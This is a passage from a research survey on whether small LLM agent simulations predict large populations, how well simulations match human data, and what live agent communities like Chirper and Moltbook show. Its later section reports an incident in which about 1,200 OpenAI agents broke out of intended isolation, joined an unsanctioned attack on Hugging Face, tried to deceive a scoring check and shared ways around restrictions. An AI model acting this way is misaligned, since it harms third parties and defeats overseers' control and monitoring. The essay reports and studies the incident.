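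A correction factor wouldn't solve the problem. Baumann and Starnini derived an approximate formula for the error and found that it could differ by a factor of two between posts on the same network, even when agents' responses to those posts depended about equally on the number of contacts. Near a tipping point, the formula also multiplies small mistakes by $1/(1-G')$, where $G'$ is the average number of further links to sharing agents that one extra such link creates. A mistake doubles if $G'$ is 0.5 and grows twentyfold if it is 0.95. It is therefore harder to predict whether a post will spread at all than how far a successful one will go.

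The study covers one small model, one prompt and four posts. Its networks also contain few triangles of mutual contacts. These triangles are common in real social networks and make the theory less accurate.

### Contact numbers that a small test never reaches

An agent in a group of 25 can have at most 24 contacts. In Barabási–Albert and similar networks, the largest hub grows roughly with the square root of the population, from around 100 contacts among 1,000 agents to around 3,000 among a million. A small test can't include such hubs, and its results are a poor guide to how they will behave. If an agent with 3,000 contacts still needs about 10% of them to share a post, it will share only after 300 have, but if the required number levels off at 20, it will share after 20. Measuring every combination up to 3,000 contacts would take about 900 million queries per post.

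How much these agents matter depends on the network. In a Barabási–Albert network with a million agents, only about 2.5% of links would lead to agents with more than 155 contacts, but 15% would lead to agents with more than 24. Some of the networks Passaro and colleagues used are more uneven, and in a million-agent version of those, about 10% of links would lead to agents with more than 155 contacts.

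A few hubs, the agents with the most connections, can decide the outcome. Passaro and colleagues started naming-game populations of 10,000 in agreement on one of two words, then added committed agents that always used the other. On their most uneven network, the median fraction of committed agents needed to overturn the agreement was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they occupied the least connected positions. A prediction that is wrong about the hubs could therefore be badly wrong about the whole population.

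The number of contacts in an agent's prompt doesn't always grow with the population. Baumann and Starnini treat links as mutual, but on X an account with a million followers may follow only fifty people, and only those fifty would appear in its prompt. In OASIS's million-agent run, ordinary agents started out following about four or eight accounts, depending on the number of core users rather than the size of the population. A small test could cover every number of contacts these agents start with, but it might not cover the like counts, which can keep growing with the population.

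Results from small networks would probably apply better to large ones if the platform showed agents "20% of the accounts you follow" instead of "20 out of 100", because agents couldn't then respond to the number of contacts.

### When the table is right but the average is wrong

In the naming game, the prompt doesn't mention an agent's contacts, so the same table of word choices applies to every agent in a network. The mean-field equation can still fail, because it treats an agent's partners as random members of the population. On a sparse network, an agent repeatedly meets the same few neighbours, so their memories become correlated.

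Passaro and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old". Populations in which any agent could meet any other never reached agreement, but every population did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When each agent still had four neighbours but these were reshuffled before every meeting, agreement disappeared again. The table was the same throughout, so the lasting relationships must have produced the agreement.

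The network connecting agents can also change which option a population settles on. GPT-4o populations choosing between "she" and "he" almost always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The effect became stronger as the population grew, so it isn't a finite-size effect. Using the table to simulate agents on the actual network is therefore safer than solving an equation for an average agent.

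Itkin examined a different problem with averages, using formulas fitted to DeepSeek's decisions about work and spending in a simulated economy. When every agent saw the same price signal, the error from replacing the population with one average agent shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. When each agent saw a slightly different signal, the error for spending would keep shrinking until the population reached about 25,000 agents, but the error for work levelled off at about 29 agents. Willingness to work changes unevenly with the signal, so the average response differs from the response to the average signal. The simulated agents followed the fitted formulas, so the test doesn't show how well those formulas would predict live agents.

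### Memory, conversation and changing goals

Memory multiplies the number of entries in the table, just as it multiplies the number of archetypes. In the naming game, an agent that remembers its last $H$ meetings can be in $(4^{H+1}-1)/3$ states. That is 1,365 states for five meetings, about 1.4 million for ten and about 1.5 trillion for twenty.

Leaving memory out of the table can cause large errors. In the earlier example, an agent with five chances to share, each with probability 0.1, had a 41% chance of sharing at least once. If it remembered its first refusal and always stuck to it, that chance would be 10%.

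Some memories may be short enough to handle. When Itkin gave DeepSeek a controlled history of messages, the earlier messages together had 47% as much weight as the latest one, and nearly all of that weight came from the few just before it. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) tested live agents on networks with memories of two, five and ten meetings, but only in groups of 16, according to Passaro and colleagues. Tests that small can't show whether errors from a shortened memory build up in a large population.

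Personas create a similar problem. Suppose agents share a post with an average probability of 0.5 at each exposure. If they are all alike, 88% will have shared it after three exposures. If half of them always share and the other half never do, the figure stays at 50%. A researcher who pooled the answers of randomly chosen personas would measure 0.5 in both cases. An agent's response can also depend on who shared the post, which a count of contacts leaves out. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites studies in which models agreed more often with peers whose personas matched theirs, and adopted wrong answers more often from similar sources.

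El and colleagues ran the nearest test with free text, in which agents wrote each other short messages with a reason for their position. The researchers' formula predicted each agent's next opinion from its persona, the question and its neighbours' current positions, ignoring what the messages said. On a scale where always predicting no change scores 50%, the formula scored 75–86% one round ahead and 61–77% when predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions. It did better on totals, such as the share of communities that reached a clear majority, and its predicted shares were typically within three to five percentage points of the real ones.

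But El and colleagues fitted the formula to the behaviour of whole communities, so the study doesn't show that tests on isolated agents would have been enough. The agents also forgot earlier rounds. The largest communities had only 64 members and used other models, and the researchers appear to have fitted the formula to them separately, so the study didn't test whether a fit at one size predicts behaviour at another.

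Predicting a population would be harder still if agents could change each other's goals. A message might persuade an agent to join a boycott and then judge every post by whether it helps the boycott. The agent's answers to the original prompt, about maximizing engagement, would no longer describe its behavior. The table would need an entry for every goal that might arise, which is impossible to list in advance if agents are free to invent goals. No published study seems to have tested single-agent predictions on such a population, or on a large one whose agents have long memories and converse freely.

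### A test across sizes

Baumann and Starnini's design could be extended to test whether small populations predict large ones:

1. Measure the responses of single agents, but only up to the contact numbers in a 1,000-agent network. Use them to predict the cascades and tipping points for 10,000 and 100,000 agents, and publish the predictions before running anything larger.
2. Run live populations of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 on the same kind of network. Most seed fractions should be close to the predicted tipping point, where wrong predictions are easiest to detect.
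3. If the predictions fail at the larger sizes, measure the hubs' responses and predict again. If this removes the error, unmeasured contact numbers were the cause. If it doesn't, something else that matters must have changed with size.
4. Add memory, personas and written messages one at a time, and repeat the comparison after each. Baumann and Starnini suggest refining the response in such steps until the predicted and simulated behaviour agree.

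The live runs would be expensive but possible. With six contacts per agent, a cascade among 100,000 agents needs at most about 600,000 decisions, roughly as many as in OASIS's million-agent run.

Before going from 100,000 agents to a million, researchers should see no sign that the prediction error grows between 1,000 and 100,000 agents. The larger population should also contain few situations that nobody has measured. They could check for such situations in advance by simulating a million agents from the table, with estimates filling the gaps, and recording every situation that comes up. This needs no model calls, and it would show which missing situations matter. Measuring those would probably take far fewer than the 900 million queries needed for a complete table.

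## How well do large simulations match human data?

A simulation of a million agents is useful to a social scientist only if people would behave similarly. Researchers have compared several large platforms with human data, but most of these comparisons used far fewer agents than the platforms can support, or agents that never interact.

| Test | Agents | Human data | What the researchers compared |
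|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cascades (Yang and colleagues) | 100–700 per story | 198 stories | Spread over 150 minutes |
| US election (Zhang and colleagues) | 331,836, without interaction | State results | Winners and vote shares |
| Spending in China (Zhang and colleagues) | 16,000, without interaction | Official averages for 31 regions | Average spending in eight categories |
| Hurricane (Piao and colleagues) | 1,000 | Nine days of mobility data | Rise and fall of daily trips |
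| Basic income (Piao and colleagues) | Not reported | A cash experiment in Texas | Direction of two effects |

Chopra and colleagues' simulation of New York is an exception, because they tested it at its full size of 8.4 million agents against infection and unemployment figures. But the language model supplied only a few hundred answers per step, and standard formulas computed much of the rest.

### Replaying real cascades

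The Twitter test is the most direct check on how agents influence each other. Yang and colleagues took 198 stories from two collections of rumours, which record who reposted each story and when. They downloaded the users' profiles, follow lists and some earlier posts, used these to turn the users into agents, and released each story again among them. For 50 time steps, agents could like, repost, follow or do nothing.

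The researchers then compared three curves with the real ones: scale (how many users had taken part), depth (the longest chain of reposts) and maximum breadth (the largest number of users at the same distance from the original post). The error for each curve is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{y^{\text{real}}_n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y^{\text{sim}}_i - y^{\text{real}}_i\right)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the curve's value at minute $i$ and $n$ is the last minute. If a story really reached 200 users and the simulation was off by 60 users throughout, the error would be 30%. That is about the average that Yang and colleagues report across the three curves.

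It is hard to tell whether an error of 30% is good. For a story that spreads at a steady rate, a simulation in which nobody reposts would have a 58% error in scale. A flat line at half the final number would have a 29% error, although drawing it requires knowing that number. The researchers compared OASIS with altered versions of itself, but not with simple curves like these or with a conventional model of contagion.

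The setup also makes it easier for the simulation to match the data. The users come from the record of reposts, so the agents seem to represent people who shared the story. People who saw it and scrolled past are missing. The test therefore measures when, and through whom, a story reaches its known sharers, but not whether it would spread in a population where most people ignore it. Including only sharers also limits how much the simulation can overestimate reposts. If 80% of the eventual sharers had reposted within 150 minutes, the simulated number could be at most 25% too high.

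Averaged over all the stories, the simulated scale and breadth were not clearly higher or lower than the real curves. But the researchers point out that an average can hide errors, because a story that spreads too far cancels out one that doesn't spread far enough.

Simulated cascades were too shallow, even on average. Yang and colleagues think their recommender and thin user profiles capture the reach of famous accounts better than the role of intermediaries who pass stories on. This is a serious weakness for studying cascades, in which influence has to travel from agent to agent. A simulation with too much broadcasting and too little resharing can match the total size of a cascade but respond wrongly when a researcher adds agents or removes a popular account.

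Much of the fit with human data depends on the platform around the agents. The replays generally became less realistic without the recommender or the users' real activity patterns. The fit was also much worse when a small general-purpose model matched posts to users. Because the activity patterns came from real data, some of the realistic timing was already in the input.

Chance also affects the results. The researchers replayed two stories ten times each. The curves stayed close together for the story with no competing posts, but only six of the ten runs gave similar results for the story that competed with 33 posts. In the million-agent simulation, stories competed with hundreds of thousands of posts, and the researchers appear to have run it only once.

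The language model's training data may have covered some of the Twitter stories, which date from 2016 or earlier. The model probably hadn't memorized the minute of each repost, but it could have learned which stories became famous or turned out to be false.

No human record existed to compare with the million-agent run. That run had more than 1,400 times as many agents as the largest population in the cascade test. The largest OASIS test with human data, the herding experiment, had only 3,600 agents.

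### A poll of 330,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues' three tests on SocioVerse all use questionnaires, which agents answer without influencing each other. The tests can show how well agents represent people, but not whether a large population of agents herds or polarizes as people do.

In the election test, Qwen2.5-72B correctly predicted the winner in 92% of states, or 47 out of 51 if Washington, D.C. counts as a state. Its typical error in vote share was 3.7 percentage points. It correctly predicted the winner in 80% of battleground states, where its typical error was 3.1 points.

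These results are less impressive given that simply copying each state's previous result would have produced the right winner in 46 of 51 cases in 2020 and 45 in 2024. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which election they simulated. If it was 2020, the models' training data probably included the result, and if it was 2024, the data could still have included how each state had voted before.

The agents' profiles also included party and ideology, in proportions matched to each state, so much of the result was already in the inputs. When the researchers tested this in the battleground states, removing users' past posts from the prompts increased the error in vote share by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. When they also replaced the matched demographics with random ones, the error rose to between 32 and 39 points.

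Counting correct winners is a weak test. Without matched demographics, the models still predicted the right winner in 60% to 67% of the battleground states. Llama 3's share of correct winners rose from 53% to 60% without them, even though its error in vote share grew from 5 points to 39.

The spending test compares averages. Zhang and colleagues also report a close match in distribution, by which they mean how the average budget is divided among food, housing and other categories. Neither comparison measures differences between people, which simulated respondents tend to understate. The answer options also limited how wrong an agent could be. For food, they ranged from "below 500" to "above 1000" yuan a month. The models may also have learned the official spending figures in training, since these are public.

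The third test, on reactions to the release of ChatGPT, compared agents only with other agents. The researchers used only posts from before the release, but this couldn't remove what the models had learned about ChatGPT in training.

### A hurricane and a monthly payment

Piao and colleagues come closer to testing a change over time. They simulated 1,000 residents of Columbia, South Carolina, who received weather updates during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The share of agents who travelled fell from between 70% and 90% to about 30%, then recovered. Real trips also fell and recovered, although the curves differed somewhat around the low point. The researchers normalized the number of trips, so the match covers the shape of the curve, not the amount of travel.

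Piao and colleagues label 31 August to 2 September as the landfall period, but Dorian was still near the Bahamas then and didn't pass the South Carolina coast until 5 September. The three labeled days were also the Labor Day weekend. If the holiday caused most of the real dip, the simulated dip matched it but had a different cause.

In the basic income test, agents received $1,000 a month. Their consumption rose and their depression scores fell, as in the Texas experiment. Most people could predict the direction of both changes without a simulation, and the Texas results may have been in the model's training data. A stronger test would compare the size of the effects with those in Texas, or check whether the simulation could reproduce a surprising result.

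The other experiments have even less human data to support them. In one, six research teams tried to persuade 200 simulated residents of Beijing to travel in greener ways. Appeals to personal moral duty generally worked better than messages about what others expect. This agrees with earlier research on people, but the teams didn't try their campaigns on real residents. In the abstract of the journal version, published in July 2026, Piao and colleagues still describe the platform's results as aligned with real-world experiments. In most cases, this means an effect went in the expected direction.

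### The case against relying on agents alone

Li and Tao argue that AI agents alone are not yet sufficient for social simulation. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Researchers mostly design and test agents to be plausible in a role.
2. A simulation used as scientific evidence needs more than that. It has to show how people would act if their incentives, information or rules changed.
3. Plausible text is poor evidence of this, because many different ways of making decisions can produce equally convincing text.
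4. Even very human-like agents wouldn't be enough, because group outcomes also depend on who sees what, who acts when and which actions the rules reward.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which interacting agents represent people. The main forms of validation were the judgement of researchers, crowd workers or other language models (12 studies), loose comparison with well-known social patterns (14), and data from people (12), with some studies using more than one. Only three studies checked internal consistency, for example by testing whether small changes in the setup altered the result.

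Larooij and Törnberg use a standard called operational validity, which requires a model to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. A simulation that only suggests ideas for experiments can be fairly rough, but one that helps a government choose between policies has to get the effects of those policies right. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the most rigorous studies in their review don't adequately show operational validity.

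Li and Tao support the third premise by pointing out that a persona leaves much unspecified, so the model fills the gaps, often with stereotypes. Small changes in wording can also change what an agent does. They don't think further training solves this, since it usually rewards agents for imitating what people write rather than what they decide. The earlier experiment, in which political division faded as researchers deleted details from the personas, shows how much the wording can matter.

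The OASIS tests support the fourth premise, because changing the recommender or the activity schedule greatly altered how stories spread, even with the same agents. But they also show that some platforms already model the environment. The shallow cascades suggest that the simulated recommender on these platforms isn't realistic enough.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make agent-based models harder to validate. Researchers can't easily trace why a language model gave a particular answer. Agents may misrepresent social groups or describe experiences they never had. A language model may also reproduce a historical event from its training data, which the researcher may mistake for a result of the agents' interaction.

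Some critics want simulations to pass stricter tests before anyone uses them to draw conclusions about society. One example is the 2026 paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*.

### Can comparisons be right when the numbers are wrong?

One defence of these simulations is that they may predict the difference in support between two policies even if they get the level for each one wrong. If agents overstate support by ten points for both policies, the errors cancel when a researcher subtracts one result from the other.

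A simulation with inaccurate results can still get the difference between two conditions right, but only if the error is the same in both. In OASIS's herding test, agents came close to the human scores after an initial like but not after an initial dislike, so the simulated difference between the two was wrong as well. Similarly, if agents change their minds twice as often as people do, a simulation might still rank two advertising campaigns correctly, but it could wrongly favour advertising over a tax whose effect it doesn't exaggerate.

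Another defence is that rule-based models face the same difficulties. Larooij and Törnberg's own history of the field supports this. Modellers often chose rules because they seemed sensible, and flexible models could fit almost any data. Other researchers could rarely replicate the results, and some findings came from software bugs. Researchers who reject language models therefore can't assume that older models are more reliable. In Gu and colleagues' study of opinions and networks, language models did better than a conventional model on one measure and worse on another.

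But this defence doesn't show that either kind of model is accurate, and they differ in two important ways. A researcher can read a fixed rule and change one part of it to see what happens. A fixed rule also can't contain the result of an election unless somebody writes it in.

### More agents, same bias

A model's bias is one of the shared errors that don't cancel out in a larger population. If independent agents' answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the model has a bias of $b$, the typical error of the average is

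$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $N$ grows. In the election test, a state with 7 million people would have about 7,000 agents, so random error would be about 0.6 points. The best model's typical error in the battleground states was 3.1 points. With a hundred times as many agents, it would still be about 3.0.

Adding agents can make a biased result look misleadingly certain. Suppose opinion is evenly split, the model has a bias of 3 points, and a researcher who doesn't know about the bias calculates a 95% confidence interval from the number of agents.

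| Agents | Typical total error | Reported margin of error | Chance that the interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 points | ±9.8 points | 91% |
| 1,000 | 3.4 points | ±3.1 points | 53% |
| 10,000 | 3.0 points | ±1.0 points | Almost 0% |
| 1 million | 3.0 points | ±0.1 points | Almost 0% |

Adding agents makes a simulation's estimate somewhat more accurate, but the margin of error shrinks much faster. A researcher with 100 agents would be right to be cautious, but with a million, even a tiny difference caused by prompt wording would be statistically significant.

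Interaction can make this worse, because a population may amplify a small bias, as in the naming game, instead of just averaging it.

Comparing simulations with more human outcomes would help more than adding agents. Yang and colleagues report that 300 agents take 26 minutes to complete 30 steps on one graphics processor. At that speed, the processor time used for a week-long million-agent run would be enough to replay about 5,500 real cascades of 300 users for the full 150 minutes, nearly 28 times as many as they tested.

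## What do real populations of AI agents show at comparable size?

Large populations of language-model agents also exist outside researchers' simulations. Since 2023, tens of thousands of them have posted on social media sites built for AI agents, and in July 2026 over a thousand agents at OpenAI worked together without permission. Nobody designed these populations as experiments, and none has a smaller version to compare it with. But they can show whether agents herd, polarize or become alike when they run for days or months without a researcher's scenario.

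### A year on Chirper

Chirper.ai, an imitation of X, opened in April 2023. A person creates an account, writes a backstory for it and then watches a language model run it. By July 2023, the site had over 45,000 accounts, all running on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). An agent can post, reply, like, follow, search the web or look at trending posts, and it has a memory of its past actions.

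*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed about 7 million English posts by 32,000 active agents from the site's first 13 months. Agents tended to link to similar agents. Posts by members of the same community were 1.22 times as similar as posts by agents from different communities. This preference existed before the agents had any contact, since they were 1.91 times as likely to follow an agent with similar posts as to follow a random one.

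The similarity between an agent and those it was linked to also rose about sixfold over a year, including among 4,805 agents without a backstory. Over the same period, agents' posts moved away from their backstories. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence, but they call their study descriptive rather than causal. If all the agents were drifting towards one style, linked agents would become more alike even without influencing each other. The posts also became easier for AI-text detection software to recognize over time, which fits this explanation.

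Information about an agent's neighbours also helped predict its politics, but only a little. A classifier given the agent's backstory alone scored 64 out of 100, and adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 69. Part of the gain could come from agents choosing neighbours who were already similar to them.

About 31% of the agents wrote at least one toxic post. Among people, toxic users tend to link to other toxic users, and this tendency was weaker on Chirper. Assortativity measures the tendency, and is 0 if links are unrelated to a trait and 1 if they only connect users who share it. It was 0.064 on Chirper, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. When only users with at least four toxic posts counted as toxic, it was 0.100 on Chirper, compared with 0.200 and 0.228 in the human networks.

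### Strong opinions, mixed company

Hashemi and Macy report that agents on Chirper took more one-sided political positions than people do, but were more likely to follow each other across party lines. The agents' polarization score was 0.78, against 0.33 to 0.42 for people, and their political assortativity was only 0.13, against 0.58 for people.

The analysis covered 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative agents. If both groups had equally many links per agent, about 26% of links would connect the two sides by chance. An assortativity of 0.13 would lower this only to about 23%, while the human value would lower it to 11%. Chirper's agents were therefore divided in opinion, but their links did not separate them into two groups. The polarization score may be too high because the researchers left out agents whose posts were politically mixed or moderate.

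In Michailidis and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, agents from different parties formed almost no links until the researchers removed political details from the personas. Chirper's backstories were more often about AI, anime or cats, so the comparison suggests that the personas created much of the simulated division.

Chirper's agents also seemed divided over humans, using hashtags such as #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. GPT-4o mini rated each post about humans as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and the agents' average ratings clustered near −1 and 1. But an agent with only one such post must average exactly −1, 0 or 1, so some of the clustering could come from agents that rarely wrote about humans.

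### How many agents were on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Owners connect their own agents, typically with OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI assistants, whereas Chirper runs its agents itself. Within days, screenshots of Moltbook agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete had spread around the world.

The site claimed 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated them, as Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts. A security flaw also allowed people to post as any agent. To estimate how many agents acted on their own, Li used the fact that OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more. An agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while an owner who tells it to post now will disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient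 of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the times between posts}}{\text{average time between posts}}$$

Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. The table covers 14 days of activity.

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Claimed agents | 1.5 million |
| Agents that posted or commented | 55,932 |
| Agents with at least five posts | 9,838 |
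| – regular timing (autonomous) | 1,510 (15.3%) |
| – mixed timing | 2,941 (29.9%) |
| – irregular timing (human-influenced) | 5,387 (54.8%) |

Fewer than 4% of the claimed agents were active, and about 0.1% were both active enough to classify and clearly regular. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The timing test probably misses many autonomous agents. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent can also post irregularly because another agent mentions it, its owner's laptop shuts down or it decides to stay silent. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, its CoV is $\sqrt{1-p}$, so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. A single long gap can raise the CoV even more. An agent with ten posts spaced exactly four hours apart, except for one gap of 48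 hours, has a CoV of about 1.6 and would count as human-influenced.

Moltbook went offline for 44 hours during the study, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li treats this as confirmation of the method. The difference suggests that these agents had attentive owners, but not that the owners decided what the agents wrote.

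The test can also err in the other direction, since an owner can tell an agent to advertise a cryptocurrency and then leave it to post on a schedule. Promotional language was unrelated to regular timing. The 15.3% is therefore a rough estimate of how many agents ran on a schedule, not of how many chose their own goals.

### Plenty of posts, little exchange

A few accounts produced much of Moltbook's activity. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data until the site intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. In a separate 15-day sample, *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one author with 6,384 posts, an average of one every three and a half minutes. Upvotes were also concentrated, with 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of them in an earlier study cited by *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026).

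This looks like the runaway success of a few songs in Hashemi and colleagues' herding experiment, but ranking, coordinated accounts or differences in quality could also concentrate votes. Moltbook has no parallel worlds in which to check whether other posts could have won.

Conversations were short. Half the posts in a data release of 290,251 had three comments or fewer, according to *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026). Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Autonomous agents returned each other's comments 23 times less often than people do. Exchanges were shallow in simulation, as on the live site: OASIS's replays of Twitter stories also produced chains that were too short.

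Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether Moltbook's agents changed in response to others. They took each agent's posts in groups of ten and checked whether the next ten were closer in meaning to the posts with the most votes than to those with the fewest. The next ten were no closer, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes. They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, commenting didn't bring the agent's writing any closer to that post.

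They found no lasting leaders either, as the most influential accounts changed from day to day. When they posted questions asking who the site's influential users were, the answers didn't agree, and some referred to users or posts that did not exist.

The site's average content stabilized quickly, while individual posts remained diverse. But a daily average over tens of thousands of posts can be stable even if the agents never read each other's posts, so the stability isn't evidence of a shared culture.

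Chirper's agents seemed to influence each other and Moltbook's did not, but the studies measured different things. Hashemi and Macy followed linked agents for up to a year, while Li and colleagues looked for changes during Moltbook's first few weeks. The Moltbook study also had better controls, because it compared each result with shuffled votes or random posts. Researchers could apply the same controls to Chirper's data to check whether linked agents grew more alike than unlinked ones over the same period.

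### Norms or shared instructions?

*MoltNet* (2026) gives the best evidence for shared norms on Moltbook. Most of the site's topic forums had their own recurring types of post, and agents objected to posts that broke the pattern, such as those for mbc-20, a token-trading system created on Moltbook.

Such patterns can arise without interaction. A study that Li cites found that about a third of the messages in an early sample were copies of viral templates. Moltbook also gives agents a file of suggestions on how to use the site, and posts that followed them received 4.9 times as much engagement as others. Agents that read the same file might behave alike without learning anything from each other. Researchers could test whether agents do learn from each other by checking whether new agents in a forum adopt its particular habits, and whether they drop those habits after moving to another forum.

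Moltbook's agents may also be more varied than most simulated populations. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compares the site with simulated discussions in which the personas varied but the model stayed the same. Moltbook's discussions covered a wider range, possibly because its agents use several families of models. Human owners also add variety, and an interview study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), examines their part in keeping the agents' posts novel.

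### Twelve hundred agents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents difficult cybersecurity tasks, many of them impossible, to test the models' abilities. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

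These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and they examined the records at OpenAI's offices. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, about 95% of them on an unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

How cohesive the agents look depends on which ones we count. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack took part, compared with about 58% of all agents that ever used the board. The 700 were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had started. Most of the others apparently never found the board, and the report doesn't show what they would have done if they had. A shared model was therefore not enough to bring the agents together without a way to communicate.

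Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within a day, after one agent shared a successful result. The speed of the rise suggests that agents influenced each other, but they weren't necessarily herding. They had similar tasks and obstacles, so news of a success gave them a reason of their own to join. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the reasons mentioned included information about how their work would be scored (97 agents), an assignment from another agent or a division of labour (25), and helping their peers or the group (21).

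Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to contact an outsider; the agent that had proposed the plan then dropped it. In the records they searched, a handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agents also divided up work. One coordinator issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for the others. At other times they duplicated work, overwrote each other's files or ignored requests to wait. The group-size limits that De Marzo and colleagues measured don't rule out this kind of cooperation, because it didn't require unanimity.

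The agents wrongly assumed throughout that the scoring program would inspect the record of how they had reached their answers, and they put great effort into deceiving a check that OpenAI wasn't using. But other agents quickly refuted a mistaken prediction about when their computers would restart, because everyone could see that it had failed. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the agents to people who improvise communication during disasters, and argues that such a group's ability to correct its errors depends partly on whether its members can check claims. This could also apply to simulated rumours. Most simulated platforms give agents no way to check whether a story is true, so false stories may last longer there than among agents with access to evidence.

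Simon also discusses an earlier incident that began in May. OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to an abandoned wiki under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The two cases show that the behaviour wasn't a single accident, but they aren't independent, because both populations came from the same developer. Simon warns against treating either population as a single actor, because some agents declined to join or challenged the others.

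The July evidence calls for caution, partly because the records covered only agents that had used the board. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the cooperation. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they warn that this may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

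### Simulated publics and deployed copies

The live populations differ from each other at least as much as they differ from a simulation. The table compares them with OASIS's million-agent run.

| | OASIS | Chirper | Moltbook | July incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active agents | About 453,000 | 32,000 | 55,932 in two weeks | About 1,200 |
| Models | One small open model | GPT-3.5 in 2023 | Several families | About 95% one model |
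| Goal | Act as an invented user | Act out a backstory | Whatever the owner sets | Solve a technical task |
| Memory | Own earlier actions | Own posts and actions | Depends on the owner's setup | Long records of the agent's own work |
| Tools | Actions on the site | Actions on the site and web search | Depends on the owner's setup | Programming tools |
| Human role | Researchers write the prompts | Owners write the backstory | Owners can step in at any time | Staff set the tasks |

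Several findings from simulations also appear in at least one live population. Attention concentrates on a few posts, most accounts do little, and agents link to similar agents. In July, agents also joined an activity that others had started, and a shared mistake persisted. The sharp separation between political parties did not reappear on Chirper, and Li and colleagues found neither mutual influence nor consensus on Moltbook.

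Population size doesn't explain this pattern. The smallest of the three live populations was by far the most cohesive, and the much larger Moltbook showed little sign of acting together. The July agents had similar tasks, could use each other's discoveries and mostly ran on one model. Moltbook's agents had different owners and purposes, and usually gained nothing from reading a reply. All of these conditions differ at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the cohesion came from the shared model.

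A simulation of people on social media is only indirect evidence about deployed copies of one model, because copies of an assistant usually don't have the personas that simulated people do. If better personas make simulated voters more varied, the simulation becomes a better model of voters but weaker evidence about a thousand assistants with the same instructions.

The simulations also mostly measure opinions, whereas cohesion among deployed agents depends on what they do. Agents don't need to share opinions to divide up a task, and agreeing about gun control doesn't mean they will act together. A simulated agent also risks nothing by reposting a story, while some of the July agents gave up their chance of completing their own task.

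Researchers could test this more directly by giving agents a harmless task, ordinary work tools and a permitted way to communicate. They could run groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with one model or several, and with messages switched on or off. The groups without messages would show how often copies of a model make the same choice independently. Any further agreement in the groups with messages would come from communication, and researchers could see whether it grew with the number of agents or shrank when the models were mixed.
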